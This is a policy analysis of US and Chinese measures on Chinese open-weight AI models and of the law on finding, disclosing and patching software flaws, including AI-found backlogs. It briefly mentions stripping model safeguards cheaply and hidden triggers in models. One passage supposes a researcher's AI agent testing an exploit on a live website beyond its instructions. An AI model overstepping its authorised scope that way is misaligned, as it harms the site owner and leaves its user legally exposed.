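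**Dependence.** The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly apt, because network equipment needs parts and updates from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. The committees expect replacing a model to take months, rather than the years needed to replace network equipment. But models are harder to trace, as the committees point out, because anyone can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product.

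According to an article in Lawfare, countries that adopt Chinese AI become dependent on China through the technology needed to use the model weights. The risk of dependence is greater for a country that also buys its data centres from China than for a company like Airbnb.

**Copied technology.** US officials accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Under a ban on use, those laboratories would lose influence and future customers, but little immediate revenue from users like Airbnb, who pay them nothing.

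Criminals can download the same model weights as companies such as Airbnb. The committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from a recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Government contracts and official devices

A procurement ban is the easiest restriction to adopt because a government can refuse to buy a product without proving that it is dangerous. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that were pending in Congress in mid-October.

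The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models developed by "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove such models from their existing systems. Agencies also could not buy software that relies on one, so an American company whose accounting program ran on Qwen would lose its federal customers. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The government needs the research exception to test Chinese models for hidden behaviour.

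Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would also cover "derivative models", made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling a restricted model. This would stop a supplier from avoiding the ban by renaming Alibaba's Qwen. But a contractor often cannot tell which model its supplier started from, and distillation makes this harder because a model trained from scratch on DeepSeek's replies could count as derivative even though it contained none of DeepSeek's weights.

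Both proposals would prohibit agencies from using Chinese models as well as buying them, so they would apply even to a model downloaded for free. Most private companies could continue to use them.

Device bans are narrower still. CDO Magazine reported in July that several US agencies had restricted certain Chinese AI platforms. Blocking an app on official phones and laptops makes sense for DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sends prompts to servers in China. It would do little to stop officials from using DeepSeek's weights through an American cloud service, because they would see only the American company's website.

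### Whether a free download is a transaction

The broadest existing power over private users comes from Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Commerce's rules list China as a foreign adversary.

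The order defines a transaction as any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology. None of those acts requires payment or a contract. Commerce's rules also mention hosting applications for consumers to download. An American who downloads Kimi K3 has probably entered into a transaction under this wording, and so has Airbnb each time it runs Qwen.

The transaction must also involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and this condition is harder to meet. Moonshot keeps a clear interest in Kimi K3 through its licence terms for resellers. But a developer that uses a fully permissive licence keeps little beyond copyright, and US courts have not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. The order also rests on the President's sanctions powers, so the Berman Amendment's exemption for informational materials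 might protect the download even if the order's conditions are met.

Commerce has used the order against software before. In June 2024 it prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus programs in the United States or updating copies already installed. It did not penalise people who kept using the programs, and had little need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Model weights keep working without updates, so to have the same effect on Qwen, Commerce would have to prohibit use itself or act against the companies that host the model.

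The White House considered something like the second option in 2025. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Hosting companies are few and easy to identify, so such an order would be simpler to enforce than a ban on users. But no test can rule out every hidden trigger, so a company that took the guarantee seriously would probably stop offering the models.

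### Why the Entity List would not stop downloads

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items covered by the Export Administration Regulations. If the Commerce Department lists a laboratory, Americans need a licence to send it chips, software or unpublished technical information. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, not what they download from it, although Axios describes a listing as "effectively cutting off U.S. access".

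Americans can still download models from companies on the list. For example, they could download a model that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released when it was already listed. According to the two House committees, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, identified that model as the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far.

A listing can slow a laboratory's later work and make cautious companies avoid its products. However, an article in Lawfare warns that tighter export controls make Chinese firms more dependent on scarce resources and so more willing to follow their government's priorities.

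| Tool | Whom it binds | Does it cover a free download? | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Agencies and their suppliers | Yes, if it prohibits use | Two proposals before Congress in mid-October |
| Device ban | Officials using government phones and computers | Only on those devices; it misses weights on a hosted service | Several agencies restrict Chinese platforms |
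| Executive Order 13873 | Anyone under US jurisdiction | Probably, if a foreign party has an interest in the weights and the Berman Amendment does not apply | No broad commercial ban as of October |
| Entity List | Anyone supplying the listed company with controlled items | No | Z.ai already listed; no new listings over distillation as of October |

### What Washington did in 2026

The two House committees opened their investigation in April. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gave unauthorised distillation as one reason. In July the press reported that Washington was considering curbs on Chinese models, possibly including a ban. At the end of that month, the committee chairs wrote to DoorDash. In the letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s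 Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they accepted that companies might choose these models for their capability, low cost and flexibility.

The administration took no comparable step. Its August testing framework did not cover open models. Axios reported that the Commerce Department had considered Entity List designations and supply-chain restrictions, but Zhou found that by October it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Congress meanwhile took up milder legislation, which would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September.

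On 20 November the committees published their findings, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The portions of the committees' report that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The most restrictive would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Other recommendations include systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for establishing where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. The list would have to come first, because a water company, for example, needs to know which models it has before it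 can remove any.

The committees also recommend an American open-weight initiative because they found that no American model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. The report's recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or the administration acts on them.

### Carrying out a wider ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The answers depend on where the government applies the ban.

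Hugging Face is an American company and would have to delete the Chinese models' weights if the law required it, but Americans could still download them from Chinese sites or from one another. A rule for cloud companies would limit use more, because few businesses own enough hardware to run the largest models. Enforcing a rule for business users would rely on audits and whistleblowers. The government could hardly enforce a ban against somebody running a small model on a laptop.

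The case for restriction is strongest where a hidden fault would do great damage, as in a power grid, and much weaker for a chatbot that helps a guest change a booking. A grid operator cannot test for every possible trigger and may save only a little money by choosing a Chinese model. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to cut their initial costs. If he is right, they will not make the safer choice unless a rule requires it.

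Opponents reply that a ban on lawful companies would not stop attackers, and one of the House committees' own examples supports this. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing computer defences, powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting which models Airbnb may run would not have prevented these breaches. A general ban could even help criminals by depriving American defenders of cheap tools for finding software flaws.

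This reply defeats the argument for a ban meant to prevent hacking. It does not address the worries about hidden behaviour and dependence, which arise because lawful companies use the models. Those worries justify limits on using the models in defence systems and critical infrastructure, but they give little reason to prohibit ordinary commercial use.

Better American models would reduce dependence on Chinese ones without a ban, because companies could choose to switch. The US startup Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October, with 501 billion weights. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. However, criminals could download an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

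### Whether China will keep publishing weights

Chinese laboratories may restrict the supply of open weights before Washington does. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports an April 2026 finding that some had begun to keep their latest weights private because they could not afford to give away models that were expensive to train. On 8 July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

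Nine days later, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The two positions are compatible. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see a system emerging in which laboratories release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive for use in China. They attribute Beijing's support for open weights partly to China's shortage of computing power.

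A formal proposal followed on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, would add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts from export. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the draft test for large models. The restrictions would cover a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
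- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would meet the second condition. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the controls would not apply to the existing release, but they could apply to a larger successor. The Chinese draft would treat a new open release of restricted technology as an export that needs a licence, whereas US law exempts the act of publication.

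For now that licence would be easy to get. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval more or less on filing. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through an API or app without an export licence. Even an automatic licence would give the ministry advance notice of each release and a procedure it could later tighten.

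The draft's rules on hacking could matter more. They would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find vulnerabilities. A capable general-purpose model can do both. If the ministry applied these rules to such models as well as specialised tools, Chinese laboratories might have to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models.

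CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open weights may be shifting. The evidence so far suggests closer supervision more than withdrawal. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, and a week later the Chinese laboratory MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release of some of its models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available to download that month (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, but open releases have continued.

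The public comment period on the draft ended on 15 November. If Beijing adopts the controls and begins refusing licences, it could prevent models from being released, which American restrictions on users cannot do. Airbnb could keep running the Qwen models it already has, but it would need to get newer models elsewhere.

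## Rules on finding and disclosing flaws in open-source software

The rules for people who look for flaws in software and decide whom to tell are separate from, and mostly older than, the export controls, licences and bans that govern who may publish, supply or use an AI model. For example, a researcher in Texas might ask an AI model to examine an open-source library that browsers, phones and hospital scanners use to open image files. The model might find a flaw that would let a specially made image take over any device that opens it.

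### Testing a copy and testing a server

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. It also prohibits deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. The law covers practically every device connected to the internet and has no exception for people looking for flaws.

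A researcher who downloads an open-source library and runs it on her own laptop needs no further permission, because the licence already allows it. She can crash the library, write an exploit and test it there. Research on closed software carries more legal risk, because the licence may forbid reverse-engineering the program and copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, though it exempts some security research.

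But she risks breaking the CFAA if she sends the same picture to a hospital's server without permission to see whether it is vulnerable too. This is true even if she means to warn the hospital. Many companies and federal agencies publish policies that invite such tests within stated limits.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. The ruling helps researchers who misuse accounts they are allowed to have, but not those who use a flaw to enter a part of a system that is closed to them.

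Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make that kind of product safer. Someone who demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy helps researchers, but the department can withdraw it, it does not bind state prosecutors, and the computer's owner could still sue under the CFAA if the test cost the owner at least $5,000.

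The June 2026 executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It creates no new offence and does not mention good-faith research. A researcher may have more reason to worry about her own AI agent. If she tells it to test a local copy of some software, it might also try the exploit on a live website, and a court would then have to decide whether she intended that access. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises companies to restrict what their agents may do and to keep logs.

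### From private report to public notice

US law does not generally require a private researcher to report a flaw to anyone. She can keep it secret, publish it at once or, within limits, sell it. Coordinated disclosure is a professional custom, though companies that pay for reports often make it a condition of payment.

Organizations differ in how long they wait before publishing a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped finders and suppliers work together since the 1980s, normally publishes flaws 45 days after the first report. Google's Project Zero team gives suppliers 90 days to produce a patch and, if they meet that deadline, waits another 30 days for users to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team gives suppliers only seven days to produce a patch.

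A deadline pressures a company that would rather ignore a flaw. It works less well on the volunteers who maintain many open-source libraries, who may want to fix the flaw but lack the time. It also doesn't help with flaws that nobody has reported to them. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects but had disclosed only 502 of them to maintainers by 22 May.

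Once the maintainers confirm the flaw, they or a coordinator usually obtain a CVE number for it. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that the non-profit MITRE runs with US government money. Several hundred organisations can issue numbers, including large open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, has the number CVE-2014-0160.

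The number matters because thousands of products may contain the same library without mentioning it. A hospital can use it to check whether a warning from its scanner's manufacturer and one from its browser's developer concern the same flaw. The system depends heavily on one funder. In April 2025 its funding nearly ran out before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, extended MITRE's contract.

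Disclosure is harder to time for open-source software than for closed software, because a fix in a public repository can reveal the flaw before anyone announces it. Maintainers therefore often write the patch in private and release it together with the advisory and the CVE number. They may also warn the organisations that package Linux for users, whose shared mailing list has long had a 14-day limit on keeping flaws secret.

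### When a government knows first

The US National Security Agency (NSA) might find the same mistake and want to use it for spying. Under a 2017 charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies tell a board about newly found flaws that are not publicly known. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much intelligence the government could gain by using it. It is supposed to favour disclosure unless the government has a demonstrable, overriding interest in keeping the flaw secret. It reviews each secret flaw every year.

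A flaw in an image library used on millions of American devices should be a strong candidate for disclosure, but the library's wide use would also make the flaw valuable to spies. The public can hardly judge how the board resolves such conflicts, because the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but not how many it had kept. The process is set by policy rather than statute, and it exempts some flaws that agencies obtain under confidentiality agreements.

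Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before somebody leaked its exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

Under rules in force since September 2021, China requires any company that provides a network product to report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about the flaw. The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. Researchers generally may not publish details before a patch is available, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

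The case of Log4j, an open-source logging library, showed how this could affect open-source software. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains the library. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the Chinese rules allowed it. But in December the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

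Early reports could help a government warn its power companies and hospitals, but they also give its spies a list of unrepaired flaws. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traces how the ministry's reports reach organisations that work with China's main civilian intelligence service. The EU has required manufacturers to report flaws quickly since September 2026, but only those that attackers are already exploiting, which are less valuable as secrets.

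### Sending the details abroad

Suppose the library's maintainers live in Germany, and the researcher wants to send them an explanation of her exploit to show that the flaw is serious. Export controls once threatened to make that difficult.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict products connected with "intrusion software". They were worried about companies that sold spying tools to repressive governments. The agreement covered systems for creating, delivering and directing intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

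An explanation of how to exploit a flaw can be that kind of knowledge. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a US version that would require licences for almost every destination, with a presumption of refusal for tools that used unknown flaws. Security companies objected that defenders exchange such material every day. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences, some of them for conversations between its own employees. The same year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with Japan's version was legally difficult.

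Commerce dropped the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who now runs Luta Security, advised the American delegation. In 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technical knowledge would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to cyber incidents. Disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them.

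Commerce brought the controls into force in March 2022. It added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send controlled tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. ACE doesn't cover embargoed countries or, in most cases, government users in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters also can't use it if they have reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a computer without its owner's permission.

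The researcher can therefore send her explanation to the German maintainers without a licence, but she would probably need one to sell it privately to a Russian government agency. If she put it on a public website, the Export Administration Regulations would not apply to it, because they exclude published information.

The original control covered defenders' work because it described a kind of knowledge that attackers and defenders both need. The revised version works better because it also depends on who receives the information and why, but revising it took more than eight years. China's October 2026 draft, which would restrict exports of technology that helps find vulnerabilities, could repeat the mistake if it has no similar exceptions. In some cases a government can avoid the problem by naming the companies that cause the harm, as the US Commerce Department did in November 2021 when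 it put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on the Entity List.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The researcher can also report her flaw to the US government, which wants to help with the growing number of flaws that AI finds. The June order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) records. The order gave it three tasks:

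- coordinate searches for flaws, so that several organisations do not examine the same code separately;
- find flaws and check that reported ones are real;
- decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute the patches.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, so it cannot make a company report a flaw, a maintainer write a patch or a hospital install one. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that coordinating searches "only works on the people inside the tent". She thought the government could more realistically coordinate its own agencies' searches.

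Experts also doubted that companies need much help checking reports. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports somewhat outdated, because users of the best models have become better at separating real flaws from invented ones. Removing duplicates could still save maintainers a lot of work if many people use similar models to search the same library. The experts were most positive about distributing patches, since the government knows which industries hostile states and criminals are attacking and can tell those industries what to fix first.

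The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. CISA's later guidance, summarised in the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describes Gold Eagle as a way to take in and check AI-enabled reports on a large scale and remove duplicates. It does not replace ordinary disclosure. Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline, without which the clearinghouse's effect on repairs will be hard to judge.

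Reports initially went through VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC runs. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. On 17 September CISA moved its reporting to a new version that it manages itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). It automates more of the work, but someone at CISA still has to coordinate the difficult cases. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration had hollowed out the agency and should restaff it instead of building something new.

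A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target for hackers. Researchers may worry about what the government will do with their reports. The NSA helps run American cyber defence but also uses flaws for spying, and the June order does not prohibit it from using flaws reported to the clearinghouse. A clear public promise to pass every report to the maintainers would give researchers more reason to take part.

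Companies also have legal worries. Latham & Watkins point out that the order does not settle whether the public could obtain companies' reports under freedom of information law, or whether regulators could use the reports against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 fills part of this gap by protecting companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats and defences, and by limiting disclosure of that information and its use by regulators. But a stopgap measure keeps the Act in force only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035.

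### Whether the searcher's model should matter

The rules on searching, reporting and sharing are the same whether the researcher found the flaw with Kimi K3 on rented hardware or with a closed model through an API.

| Rule | What decides how it applies |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Whether the computer's owner allowed the access |
| Justice Department research policy | The researcher's purpose and the care taken to avoid harm |
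| Disclosure deadlines | When the finder reports the flaw, and whether attackers already use it |
| CVE numbering | Whether the flaw is real and separate from others |
| US equities process | Whether the value of using the flaw outweighs the need to repair it |
| China's 2021 rules | Whether the finder supplies the product, and who receives the details |
| Intrusion-software controls | What crosses the border, who receives it and why |
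| Gold Eagle | Whether somebody chooses to report |

How the researcher accesses the model can still affect the evidence. A company hosting the model may have records showing that she asked only about her own copy of the software, which would help her prove good faith. If she ran an open-weight model herself, she would have to keep her own records.

The best argument for treating flaws found with open-weight models differently is that other people are likely to find them sooner. Coordinated disclosure assumes that few others will find a flaw before the patch is ready. That assumption was not entirely safe even before capable AI models. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that 15 to 20 per cent of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. If an open-weight model can find a flaw in public code, anyone with enough computing power can repeat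 the search, and no host can notice or stop them. A flaw that only a restricted model can find is likely to stay secret for longer. On this argument, maintainers should get less time to patch a flaw before it is disclosed if the finder used an open-weight model.

The argument is right about the risk of rediscovery, but the cost of the search and the number of people who could run it matter more than whether the model's weights are public. Any paying customer can run the same search on a closed model that is on general sale, unless the host detects and blocks it. Finding a particular flaw with an open-weight model may also take so much computing that few people would try. Coordinators could ask finders about the search's cost and who could run it, and shorten the deadline when a cheap, widely available model finds the flaw. They would not need a new law, because the deadlines are only custom.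 They could also check the cost by repeating the search, whereas they usually could not verify which model the finder had used.

A legal rule that protected only researchers who used hosted models would also fail to protect those who run models on their own machines to keep information private. A hospital that found the flaw in its own modified copy of the library, for example, might use an open-weight model this way to avoid sending that code, or details of an unrepaired flaw, to another company's servers.

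## Repairing open-source software and the backlog of AI-found flaws

Once the researcher has reported the flaw in the image library, somebody has to write a patch, but the library's maintainers have no legal duty to do so. Many of them are volunteers, and open-source licences normally disclaim any warranty. Companies sell browsers, phones and hospital scanners that contain the library. The European Union makes most such companies responsible for all the code in their products, whoever wrote it. The US government mostly gives orders to its own agencies and sets conditions for its suppliers.

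### Makers, stewards and volunteers in EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. A manufacturer must deal with flaws in the whole product, including its open-source components. If a phone maker finds the flaw in the image library, it must tell the maintainers, repair its own phones and share any fix it has written. The maker must support the phone for as long as it expects people to use it, and for at least five years unless that expected life is shorter. The Act does not cover the hospital scanner, because medical devices have their own EU rules.

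An "open-source software steward" has lighter duties. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use and plays a main part in keeping it going. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, seems to fit this definition. A steward must have a written security policy, encourage its developers to handle and report flaws, and cooperate with regulators, but it does not have to produce a patch itself. No earlier law had defined this role, and Rybczynska (2025) notes in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that many questions remain about what stewards must do.

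The Act does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, or to open-source software that its makers do not monetise. Volunteers can accept donations as long as they do not intend to make a profit. A maintainer who sells support for more than it costs to provide may count as a manufacturer.

This division is sensible because the phone maker earns money from the library and has engineers who can repair it, while the volunteer may have neither. But the Act cannot make the volunteer accept the phone maker's fix, so other products that use the library may stay vulnerable.

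### Deadlines, fines and one correction

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send reports to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notice within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

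Reports of severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the second notice. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the consultancy noze, notes that the duty also covers products already on the market. Stewards must also report exploited flaws, to the extent that they take part in developing the software.

Most of the other duties, including the duty to repair components, start on 11 December 2027. For the fifteen months before that, the Act requires a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw and warn users about it, but not to fix it.

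The Act's dates have not changed since the EU adopted it, but a correction changed who can be fined. Manufacturers that break the main rules risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act was meant to exempt stewards from all fines, and small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The original exemption mistakenly omitted the highest fines, and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) added them.

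In July 2026 the European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law intended to speed up security patches. Companies had worried that a routine security fix might count as a "substantial modification", which would require them to reassess the product's compliance. That requirement could have given them a reason to delay patches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says that the final text reduces the risk that routine fixes will trigger a reassessment.

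### The American approach

A 2014 statute lets CISA issue "binding operational directives" to federal civilian agencies. On 10 June 2026, eight days after President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04 to tell agencies which flaws to repair first. CISA's authority did not come from the June order, but Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws and the speed of attacks.

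For each flaw, agencies must determine whether the affected system can be reached from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or complete control. According to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), agencies have three days, weekends included, to deal with the most dangerous combinations. Previously, most deadlines for flaws known to be in use were two to three weeks. Lesser flaws get 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade. An agency that cannot patch in time may disable the affected system or take it off the internet.

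SecurityWeek notes that an earlier directive set deadlines but did not penalise agencies that missed them. CISA's depleted workforce makes it harder for it to follow up with late agencies, and PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* (2026) describes a strategy of "ruthless" prioritisation.

The directive does not bind private companies, but the government can put similar terms in its contracts. According to a law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run systems for them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026, which is also the deadline for agencies to implement the directive fully. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*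 (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that insurers may also start to treat patching within three days as the standard for their customers.

Before a company can patch a library, it has to know which of its products contain it. A software bill of materials lists a product's components. The EU will require manufacturers to keep one from December 2027. In the United States, a 2021 executive order made such lists part of federal purchasing policy, but since January 2026 each agency has decided for itself whether to ask for one. Makers of connected medical devices, such as hospital scanners, have a direct duty in the United States that makers of most browsers and phones do not. Since 2023 they have had to give the US regulator a component list and a plan for fixing flaws before they can sell a new model.

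### What the 2026 numbers count

Reports of large numbers of AI-found flaws give very different totals because they count flaws at different stages, from suspicion to repair. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the French technology site Clubic (2026), gives the broadest count. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) covers repairs by Microsoft, which attributes them partly to language models. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) tracks the flaws that a single programme has found in open-source code.

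| Figure | What it counts | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | Flaws recorded worldwide in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 | How many are serious |
| About 1.4 per cent | The share of flaws that attackers are known to exploit | Attacks that nobody has noticed |
| More than 1,400 | Flaws that Microsoft fixed in October, more than in any earlier full year | Whether customers installed the fixes |
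| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found by 2 November | Whether most of them are real |
| 5,087 | Findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | How many are mistaken |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers had released a patch | Whether users installed it |
| 217 | Entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | The other 412 patches |

The share of flaws that are exploited has barely changed, at 1.4 per cent, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so roughly twice as many are now exploited.

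The last figure in the table comes from the security company VulnCheck. According to its analysis, reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers but not fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found a higher count of 629 on Anthropic's dashboard and adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

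Even on the higher count, maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of what Anthropic reported. In May they had patched 97 of 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share patched doubled in just over five months, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those reports are wrong or describe flaws that do not matter, so the real backlog is smaller.

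### Black October and the November outages

Several severe flaws became public in the third week of October. The worst were two in PHP, the open-source language behind nearly 70 per cent of websites. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026) reported that a large share of sites went down that week. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix the PHP flaws. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

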